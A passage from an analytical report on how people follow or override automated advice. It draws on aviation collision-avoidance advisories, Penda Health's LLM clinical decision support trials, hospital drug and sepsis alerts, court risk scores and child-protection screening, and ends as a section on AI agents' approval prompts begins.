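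However, pilots can misjudge what they see. In one of EUROCONTROL's cases, a business jet on approach received an advisory to climb because of a small Cessna. The crew could see the Cessna and kept descending, but they did not realise that it was descending too. The aircraft passed at the same height, 0.2 nautical miles apart. Following the advisory would have given them more than 250 feet of vertical separation. *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), guidance from EUROCONTROL and the airlines' trade association, IATA, also warns that the aircraft a pilot can see may not be the one that triggered the advisory.

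Michalski and Drozdowski tried to measure the harm from refusing an advisory, using the vertical distance between aircraft at their closest point. They included only encounters with a single advisory in which the aircraft passed within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The table uses Method B.

| Response | Average separation after a climb advisory (cases) | Average separation after a descend advisory (cases) |
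|---|---|---|
| Followed | 625 feet (2) | 393 feet (5) |
| Too weak | no cases | 336 feet (3) |
| No response | 297 feet (17) | 250 feet (9) |
| Opposite | 129 feet (1) | 69 feet (1) |

This pattern is what one would expect if the advice works, and the smallest separation after no response was 24 feet. But there are only 38 cases, and nobody knows how close the aircraft would have come without an advisory. Crews may also have complied and refused in different kinds of encounter. Level-off advisories showed no clear pattern, probably because most of these aircraft were due to stop 1,000 feet apart anyway. Michalski and Drozdowski state that the data confirm a safety benefit, but their statement elsewhere that the cases are too few for statistically significant conclusions is better supported.

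The evidence from serious incidents is more worrying. EUROCONTROL reviewed 90 serious losses of separation between aircraft en route, seven of them in the most severe category. In two of those seven, a crew had not followed a resolution advisory, and only luck prevented a collision. Some refusals therefore happen when the advice is badly needed, but the review can't tell us the risk per refusal because it included only encounters that had gone wrong.

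### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, air traffic control in Zurich noticed the conflict too late. Its managers had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested.

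The controller told the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. In the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out that the system was telling them to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew kept descending. Flight International reported that about 30 seconds before the collision, the controller also told them the other aircraft was at 2 o'clock, to their right, when it was at about 10 o'clock. With 8 seconds left, TCAS told the crew to climb faster.

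The Boeing's crew followed the advisory they received 36 seconds before the collision. They switched off the autopilot about 2 seconds after receiving it and took another 12 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, so their response would probably have counted as too weak in an 8-second test. TCAS then issued an advisory to descend faster, and they did. They reported the manoeuvre to the controller 13 seconds before the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

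The two resolution advisories were compatible, so the aircraft would have moved apart if both crews had followed them. If both crews had ignored TCAS, the Tupolev would have descended as the controller wanted while the Boeing stayed at about 36,000 feet, roughly 1,100 feet higher. The collision came from combining the two plans, much like the losses in the five-state example.

TCAS and the controller gave the Tupolev's crew conflicting instructions, and the crew followed the controller's, which they were already carrying out. The BFU found that the regulations and manuals from ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory, and did not clearly settle which instruction should take priority. The accident shows that a system can give correct, coordinated advice and still fail to prevent a collision because a crew follows a conflicting instruction.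 It does not show how often crews face such a conflict, how many collisions TCAS has prevented, or whether this crew would have climbed under a clearer rule.

ICAO procedures, as IATA and EUROCONTROL set them out, now explicitly require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre against an advisory, although warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority. Controllers should not try to change the flight path of an aircraft that is responding to an advisory, but they depend on the crew to tell them about it. The Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after it began.

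Engineers also changed the advice itself. Version 7.0 of TCAS could fail to reverse its instructions when one crew disobeyed and both aircraft climbed or descended together, within 100 feet of each other. Version 7.1 can detect that a crew is not complying and reverse the other crew's instructions, but only if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 seconds remain before the closest approach. Safety then depends less on the crew that disobeyed and more on how quickly the other crew can change direction.

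The clearer rule has not eliminated the problem. Five pilots in the 2017 survey gave a controller's contradictory instruction as their reason for not following an advisory. In 2011, a business jet over Switzerland received an advisory to climb, but its crew followed a controller's clearance to descend. The jet passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of an airliner. The jet's two pilots were experienced managers at their company, whose procedures required them to follow the advisory, and investigators could not explain why they had not.

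## Records from clinics

Radar shows how an aircraft moved after an advisory, but little about what the pilots knew. Medical records can be better evidence because they may include the clinician's notes from before and after the advice and some information about how the patient fared. They also come from routine care rather than cases prepared for a study.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training plus an internship. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which let clinicians click a button to get a language model's comments on a visit.

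Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. The model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these (58%) appeared in the final notes. Some may already have been part of the clinician's plan, but the figure suggests that clinicians did not reliably filter out harmful advice. The guidance must have agreed with guidelines in at least 101 of the 115 visits, so agreement with guidelines is a poor test of safety.

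In an earlier audit of 100 cases, Penda's own staff found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of visits included harmful advice, as the later reviewers found, the staff would almost certainly have found some. The two groups probably had different standards.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a second version that runs automatically. When a clinician finishes an important part of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The clinician then sees one of three responses:

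- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible safety-critical problem. It appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician can still leave the decision as it is.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. For clinicians without access, the tool ran in "shadow mode", recording its responses without showing them. Penda could therefore directly measure how often clinicians resolved a problem without advice.

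Penda's main measure of adherence was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response on any part of the notes was red. At first, this was 35% to 40% in both groups, so seeing the warnings made almost no difference. Penda then sped up the software and began a campaign to get clinicians to act on its warnings. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers told clinicians their own rate and how it compared with their colleagues', and praised those who used the tool well.

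| | First month | Main period, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Visits left in red, warnings visible | 35–40% at the start | 20% after the rate fell |
| Visits left in red, warnings hidden | 35–40% at the start | 40% |
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6.4% (could be chance) | 16.0% |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4.3% (could be chance) | 12.7% |

The error figures come from 108 physicians who rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Their ratings for the main period imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

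GPT-4o gave the advice in both periods, so the larger effect in the second period is some evidence that adherence matters. However, the software was also faster and more reliable by then. The difference between the periods could also be due to chance, since a rough calculation from the published intervals for treatment errors gives it a p-value of about 0.07.

The left-in-red rate is a risky target for managers. The model that issues a warning also determines whether the clinician has resolved it, so a clinician can clear the warning by writing what the model checks for. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and the physicians rated only the notes, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. Ranking clinicians by this rate also encourages them to follow wrong warnings.

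Even when the last response about treatment was green, physicians found treatment errors in 34% of visits, compared with 54% when it was yellow and 68% when it was red. These percentages are uncertain because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

### Whether Penda's patients did better

Penda called patients eight days after their visit, and about 39% answered. Among those who answered, 3.8% of the AI Consult group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How patients feel is also an imperfect measure of care. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

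Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and Korom and colleagues found none in which AI Consult's advice had created a new risk. But in three of the seven reports from the AI Consult group, following its warnings would probably have prevented or reduced harm. In one, an infant died after the software had repeatedly recommended oxygen. This happened in the first month, when red warnings did not always appear, so the clinician may never have seen them. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain died after the software had produced several red warnings in shadow mode, which does not show them to clinicians.

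OpenAI funded this study and took part in the analysis. A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), had funding from the Gates Foundation, and OpenAI had no role in its analysis. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed data from 9,347 patients seen between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis.

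Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 23% of the AI Consult patients but only 9% of the control patients.

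The trial rules out a large benefit more convincingly than a small one, because its designers planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Even if treatment errors caused every treatment failure and AI Consult prevented 13% of those errors, as in the earlier study, failures would fall only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment on arrival, for whom a warning might matter most. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so some clinicians in the control group had probably already learned from weeks of using AI Consult.

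Expert reviewers also examined 1,000 red warnings from the trial. They rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 20% of the warnings fully and 57% partly, and did not follow 23% (232 warnings). The reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, so in at least 484 of these the clinician had followed the advice at least partly. Like the pilots who climbed too slowly, many clinicians seem to have done some of what the system recommended but not enough, which a log of only acceptances and refusals would not show.

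### Overridden drug alerts

Most automated advice in hospitals is narrower than AI Consult's. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn about an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unusual dose. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of how doctors respond.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
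|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0% to over 80% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| All alerts, by study | 46–96% | 29–100% |

The reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, checked the doctor's reason for an override against the patient's record and published guidelines. Common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, but each study had its own criteria, which may account for some of the wide ranges.

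More recent evidence is similar. In *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) found an average override rate of 79.8% for interaction alerts. The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies they reviewed looked at what happened to patients.

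A high override rate can be reasonable when most alerts are useless. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a review of 382 alerts about drugs for which doctors often overrode alerts. Only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. A doctor who ignored all 382 would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed the 28 relevant alerts.

To calculate f_r and f_w, the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice, reviewers must check the advice that people accepted as well as the advice they overrode. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, doctors overrode 60% of interaction alerts, and reviewers judged 68% of a sample of overrides appropriate. The sample came from the doctors who overrode most often, but if it was typical, doctors wrongly overrode 19 of every 100 alerts, rightly overrode 41 and accepted 40. If all 40 accepted alerts were right, f_r would be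 68% and f_w would be 0. If only half were right, f_r would be 51% and f_w would be 33%.

### Alert fatigue

Many researchers attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, in which frequent or irrelevant alerts lead people to ignore important ones too. Skipping only useless alerts is good judgement and keeps f_w low, but fatigue is a problem because it also lowers f_r.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two possible causes of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. These were overload, when people receive more information than they can sort through, and desensitisation, when they stop noticing an alert they have seen many times.

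The results gave some support to overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. But acceptance did not vary with the number of patients or visits a clinician had. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders also did not decline over time, so there was no sign of desensitisation. However, Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

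Another explanation for the finding about repeats is that a doctor with a good reason to reject an alert usually has the same reason when it appears again for the same patient. Drug alerts could not settle the question because the typical clinician accepted almost none of them, so acceptance had little room to fall further.

Researchers rarely measure alert fatigue directly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of fatigue, which was the number of alerts. They argue that fatigue would lead people to override every type of alert at a similar rate. In one study they discuss, override rates differed significantly between types, which suggests that doctors were choosing which alerts to take seriously, though not always correctly.

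Distrust of alerts can also be mistaken for fatigue in an override log. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue, because the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them. Removing some alerts might help a fatigued clinician, but this clinician would need more effective alerts.

Ray and colleagues suggest measuring fatigue as a sustained fall from an established baseline in the rate of appropriate responses, after accounting for other causes. By that standard, the evidence for fatigue is weaker than it appears from the high override rates. At Penda, clinicians became more responsive over several weeks, although they were receiving regular coaching.

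### Sepsis alerts and the speed of the response

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients usually need antibiotics quickly. TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitors hospital records and alerts staff when a patient may have it. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians evaluated 89% of its 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals, and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

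In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues compared patients by how soon a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert. Physician's Weekly reported that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients and that the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis whom the system had identified before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed within three hours than among the rest, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These patients also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

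The comparison does not prove that a fast response saved lives, because the two groups may have differed in other ways. Clinicians can confirm sepsis quickly when the signs are obvious but may wait for more tests when they are vague. Patients with vague signs may also do worse because their illness is harder to treat or the diagnosis is less clear. A short-staffed ward may be slow to answer alerts and to provide other care.

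For example, suppose that the speed of the response has no effect on mortality, and that 10% of patients with clear signs die, compared with 25% of those with vague signs. If 72% of the patients with fast confirmation have clear signs and 50% of the others do, mortality will still be 14.2% in the first group and 17.5% in the second. This difference of 3.3 points is the same as in the TREWS study.

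Adjustment can remove the effect of differences that the hospital has recorded, such as age or blood pressure, but not the effect of a doctor's unrecorded impression. The bias could also make a real benefit from fast responses look smaller than it is, if clinicians hurry to the patients who look sickest.

Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so the comparison also cannot show how they would have fared without TREWS. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* overstates the study's findings by describing it as a trial that showed reduced mortality.

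A hospital can randomise which patients or departments get alerts, even though it can't randomly order staff to ignore them. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes such a trial in Thailand. With alerts, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is better evidence that alerts change what clinicians do, though faster antibiotics do not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

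The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* found that alert systems were associated with a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies. Together with the TREWS results, this makes a real benefit plausible, but its size is uncertain.

### What a hospital would need to log

People who test a model's accuracy usually assume that the notes are complete and that somebody reads the answer in time. Deployment records can show whether these assumptions are true. At Penda, some early warnings arrived too late or never appeared, and two clinicians could get different advice about similar patients if one wrote less in the notes.

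Timing can also make a model look better than it is. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 53% when the model used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The model had partly relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

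To estimate a joint guarantee, a hospital would need to connect the advice, the clinician's response and the patient's outcome.

| Quantity | What to log |
|---|---|
| How often the advice is wrong or missing | Every response, including silence, with expert verdicts on a random sample |
| How often clinicians follow right and wrong advice | The plan before and after the advice, with full, partial and no adherence recorded separately |
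| What clinicians do without advice | Hidden responses for a randomly chosen group of clinicians, as in Penda's shadow mode |
| How patients fare | Outcomes for everyone, including patients who go elsewhere |
| Whether any of this is changing | Dates of software updates and training, and the number of alerts per clinician |

Random assignment lets the hospital measure the joint result without first estimating f_r and f_w. The hospital still needs those rates to find out why the result is good or bad, and to predict what might happen when the model changes.

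Measuring rare harms requires far more data. In the randomised trial at Penda, reviewers attributed no serious adverse event to AI Consult among 4,693 patients. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 4,693, or about 1 in 1,600. At Penda's 400,000 visits a year, that would be roughly 250 serious events. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 visits with no such event. Penda has that many visits in nine months, but they would count as evidence only if somebody checked them for harm.

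## Records from courts, child protection and companies

Courts, welfare agencies and companies also keep records of advice and what people did with it. But a log of overrides doesn't show what would have happened if the official had followed the advice. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that only lenient mistakes are visible. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody learns whether a person kept in jail would have behaved well if released. The best studies address this by comparing decisions that are similar except for the advice or who decided.

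### Risk scores in Virginia sentencing

The Virginia risk score mentioned earlier was for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. If someone scored below a cut-off, the judge received a recommendation to keep them out of jail or prison, but could refuse it. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, first compared people just below the cut-off with those just above it, who should be nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore paid attention to the advice, but they followed fewer than half of the recommendations for leniency.

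Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect of the scores by comparing defendants who were eligible for them with those who were not, before and after the reform. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any extra change among eligible defendants is due to the scores. Overall imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not change, because judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, and the two effects cancelled out. The shift toward imprisoning riskier people should have reduced crime, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

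Age explains part of the disappointing result. The score counts youth as a strong sign of risk, but judges have traditionally been lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame. The table shows how the reform changed sentences for young defendants relative to older ones, and how it would have changed them if judges had always followed the recommendations.

| Change for young defendants, relative to older ones | Actual | With full adherence |
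|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 points | +15 points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

In the version published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence to the risk scores would have reduced imprisonment but increased sentences for young people. The effect on crime might have been small. Even the best predictions they could build explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although the scores sorted many defendants by risk.

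The scores had no detectable effect on racial disparities across the state, but the gap between Black and white defendants grew in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score. Compliance-robust advice is meant to prevent harm from this kind of selective adherence.

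Virginia also introduced a score for sex offenders, which could only raise the recommended maximum sentence. Offenders just above the cut-off got longer sentences than those just below it. But sentences for sex offenders overall became shorter after the reform, the opposite of what the state's sentencing commission wanted. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from criticism if they were lenient and the person reoffended.

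### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

A reform in Kentucky makes this idea testable because it added a recommendation to a prediction that judges could already see. Before June 2011, judges deciding bail by phone could hear whether a defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new offence was low, moderate or high. A new law then recommended "lenient bail", which requires no money, for low and moderate risks, without changing the algorithm. About 90% of cases qualified, although judges had previously granted lenient bail in only 32% of cases. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

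In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. After the law took effect, those just below the line were 13.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. The gap had been 6.1 points before the law, because the two groups had different risk labels and criminal records, so the estimated effect of the recommendation is 7.6 points. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had previously done in only about 81% of cases, and correcting for this reduces the estimate to 6.2 points. In the 2025 version, Albright estimates that lenient decisions for these borderline cases increased by 30–40%.

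The recommendation affected judges' decisions even though the risk level was already available to them, which suggests that it did more than inform them about risk. Albright argues that the law made leniency safer for judges because they could now share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. The evidence fits this explanation, but the study did not measure judges' fear of blame directly.

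The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. If judges had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail, because more of them had high scores. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the difference was between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less, so a racial gap could have arisen even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike. An audit that checked each judge separately for bias could miss it. The comparison covers bail decisions but not what defendants did afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the judges who resisted the recommendation had good reasons. The abstract and introduction of the 2025 version also omit the finding on race, which is a reason to give that finding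 less weight than the main result.

### Comparing judges with the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges were making mistakes when they overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. The study covered 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release. Out of every 100 defendants, they released about 9 and detained about 10 against the algorithm's advice.

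Strict judges usually see less misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, because they release fewer people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. But judges had detained some of those people, so nobody knows what those people would have done if released.

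Defendants reach these judges almost at random, depending on who is on duty, so Angelova and colleagues could estimate how much misconduct there would be if every defendant in a group were released. Suppose that, among defendants with scores below some cut-off, judges who release 90% see misconduct in 15% of the people they release, and judges who release 95% see it in 16%. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 17% for the whole group. The researchers repeated this for many cut-offs to get a comparison for every judge.

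On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher with the judges' overrides than it would have been under the algorithm. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

These figures depend on the extrapolation. Without it, the share of judges who did worse could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumptions made about the people in detention. But many judges released nearly everyone below most cut-offs, so the extrapolation doesn't have to go far, and several ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

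Another objection is that the judges may have had aims other than preventing misconduct. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges' reluctance to jail young people to affect bail as well as sentencing, and argue that earlier research therefore exaggerated judges' errors. In this city, however, the law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also found similar results within age groups, and when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. Other aims may explain some overrides, but probably not most of the gap.

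The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. They seem to have differed in how they used other information. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report that included details the algorithm ignored, such as the exact charges and whether the defendant was homeless. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

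A court would find it hard to give more discretion only to the better judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify that 10% reliably. The better judges had similar experience and politics to the others, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Pressure to follow the advice didn't help either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, but misconduct by defendants barely changed.

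### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

The best evidence for letting people override a system comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a screening tool has used the family's administrative records to give workers a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child will later be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the worker can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

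The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs. For example, some database queries had returned zeros when the records contained other values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen through December 2017. Most of the scores workers had seen were right or nearly right, but the errors let the researchers test whether workers followed a wrong score.

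| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | about 30% |
| All reports flagged as needing approval not to investigate | 66% |
| Reports flagged this way by mistake | 57% |

Workers investigated families about twice as often when the tool had underestimated the risk. If they had blindly followed the display, the first two rows would be the same. They also seem to have chosen well. Among the families they visited with a displayed score of 11–15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. These figures cover only the families that workers chose to investigate, so we can't tell from them how many children at risk the workers missed.

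Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They clearly corrected for these errors only among the highest displayed scores, and even there they investigated 57% of the reports that the tool had flagged by mistake. Some of those investigations were probably justified, since a family whose correct score was 17 is still at high risk. Workers declined to investigate the other 43%, which an automatic rule would have sent for investigation, but they needed a supervisor's approval each time.

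Workers investigated the reports that should have been flagged at about the same rate even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. This is reassuring but puzzling, because the investigation rate for such reports had risen from 58% to 71% after the tool arrived. If the displayed score made little difference, something else about the new system must have caused the rise. Perhaps the system led workers to pay more attention to the family's records.

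De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers heard the call itself, which the tool did not use, and could look up the correct records. Both probably helped, as did having learned to make these decisions before there was a score. People hired later would not have that experience and might do worse. The tool did not display its inputs, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if it had. But workers do not seem to have needed to notice it, since anyone who gave enough weight to the call and the records would have ended up closer to the correct score. A human reviewer may therefore limit the damage from a broken system without anyone learning that it is broken.

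The study observed trained staff making real decisions, so it is much stronger evidence about a malfunction than an experiment with hypothetical families would be. It was not a randomised trial, which would have been unethical here. Adherence did not differ between Black and white children in a way that would have widened existing disparities.

People do not always correct mistaken recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland courts, where officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences. Albright cites the same research as evidence that mistaken recommendations changed sentences in both directions.

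### Merchants, managers and packers

Companies can measure the cost of overrides in money. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report an experiment in which the car-parts retailer mentioned earlier let its merchants override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability on average but increased it for products with growing sales, so the loss on the other products must have been larger than the average.

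This suggests dividing the work differently instead of choosing between the merchants and the tool. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) proposes that the merchants choose which products to stock and the algorithm then distribute them among the stores. The algorithm would use the merchants' knowledge of the market as an input, and they would make far fewer decisions.

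Hiring shows a similar pattern. Ge and colleagues describe a study of job tests in which managers who seemed to hire against the test's recommendations made worse hires on average. This also suggests that the managers made mistakes when they overrode the test, though those who override it often may differ in other ways, such as having weaker applicants to choose from.

Average profits in a field experiment can understate the value of letting employees override pricing software, because the software may work normally throughout the experiment. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall a pricing algorithm that listed a textbook at $23 million, and another failure that priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost many small sellers up to £100,000. Almost any employee would have rejected those prices.

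Software at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, told warehouse workers which box to use for each order, but they often switched to a larger one. In *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers sometimes switched because they knew something the software didn't, and sometimes because the packing plan was too complicated to carry out. The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the recommendations for those packages in advance.

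In a randomised experiment, predicting where workers would reject the recommended box and changing the advice to match reduced the rate of switching to larger boxes from 29.5% to 23.8% for the targeted packages and cut their packing time by 4.5%. The method did not assess whether each worker was right to object, which is acceptable when choosing boxes. In a court, adjusting advice this way could build judges' prejudices into the system.

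### Informed overrides, different aims and mistakes

A refusal to follow advice can mean different things. In an informed override, the person uses information the system lacks to get a better result by the system's own measure. In a mistaken one, the person gets a worse result by the measure they are supposed to care about. Other overrides look like mistakes only because the person is pursuing a different goal.

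Virginia judges' leniency towards young offenders is the clearest example of a different aim. Judges may consider how much an offender is to blame as well as the risk of reoffending, so a more accurate risk score would not remove the disagreement and could increase it by giving more weight to age. Legislators would have to decide whether young offenders should receive longer sentences because they are more likely to reoffend. In Kentucky, the legislature wanted fewer people to face money bail, while judges had reason to worry about being blamed for a visible mistake. Calling the judges' refusals under-reliance assumes that the legislature's threshold was correct, but that threshold was a policy choice, not a prediction.

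Extra information is not enough to make an override informed. The bail judges had details that the algorithm ignored, but most of them did worse than the algorithm. Those details included both useful signals and distractions, and only a few judges could tell the two apart. The child-protection workers and the merchants, by contrast, knew something directly relevant to the system's weakness. The workers had the correct versions of facts that the tool got wrong, and the merchants knew about new products with little sales history.

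The bail and child-protection studies also tested different conditions. The bail algorithm was working as designed and made the ordinary errors of an imperfect forecast, so that study doesn't show how judges would respond to a corrupted score. The child-protection study looked at what happened when the software broke, so it doesn't show that workers improved on correct scores. The same people could well make a working system slightly worse and a broken one much safer.

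In that case, the right to override is insurance against a faulty algorithm. Suppose overrides add 2.4 percentage points of misconduct when a bail algorithm works normally and prevent 20 points when it is faulty. Keeping them would reduce average misconduct only if the algorithm were faulty more than about 11% of the time. If a fault could also cause much more serious harm than ordinary errors, overrides would be worth keeping at a far lower failure rate. The override rate doesn't help with this calculation, because the good and bad judges overrode at similar rates. An agency would have to estimate how often its system fails, how bad the failures are, and how many its staff would catch.

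## Approval prompts from AI agents

An official who overrides a risk score makes the final decision and carries it out. An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files or send messages. The person using it only answers an approval prompt, and the agent takes any action that follows.

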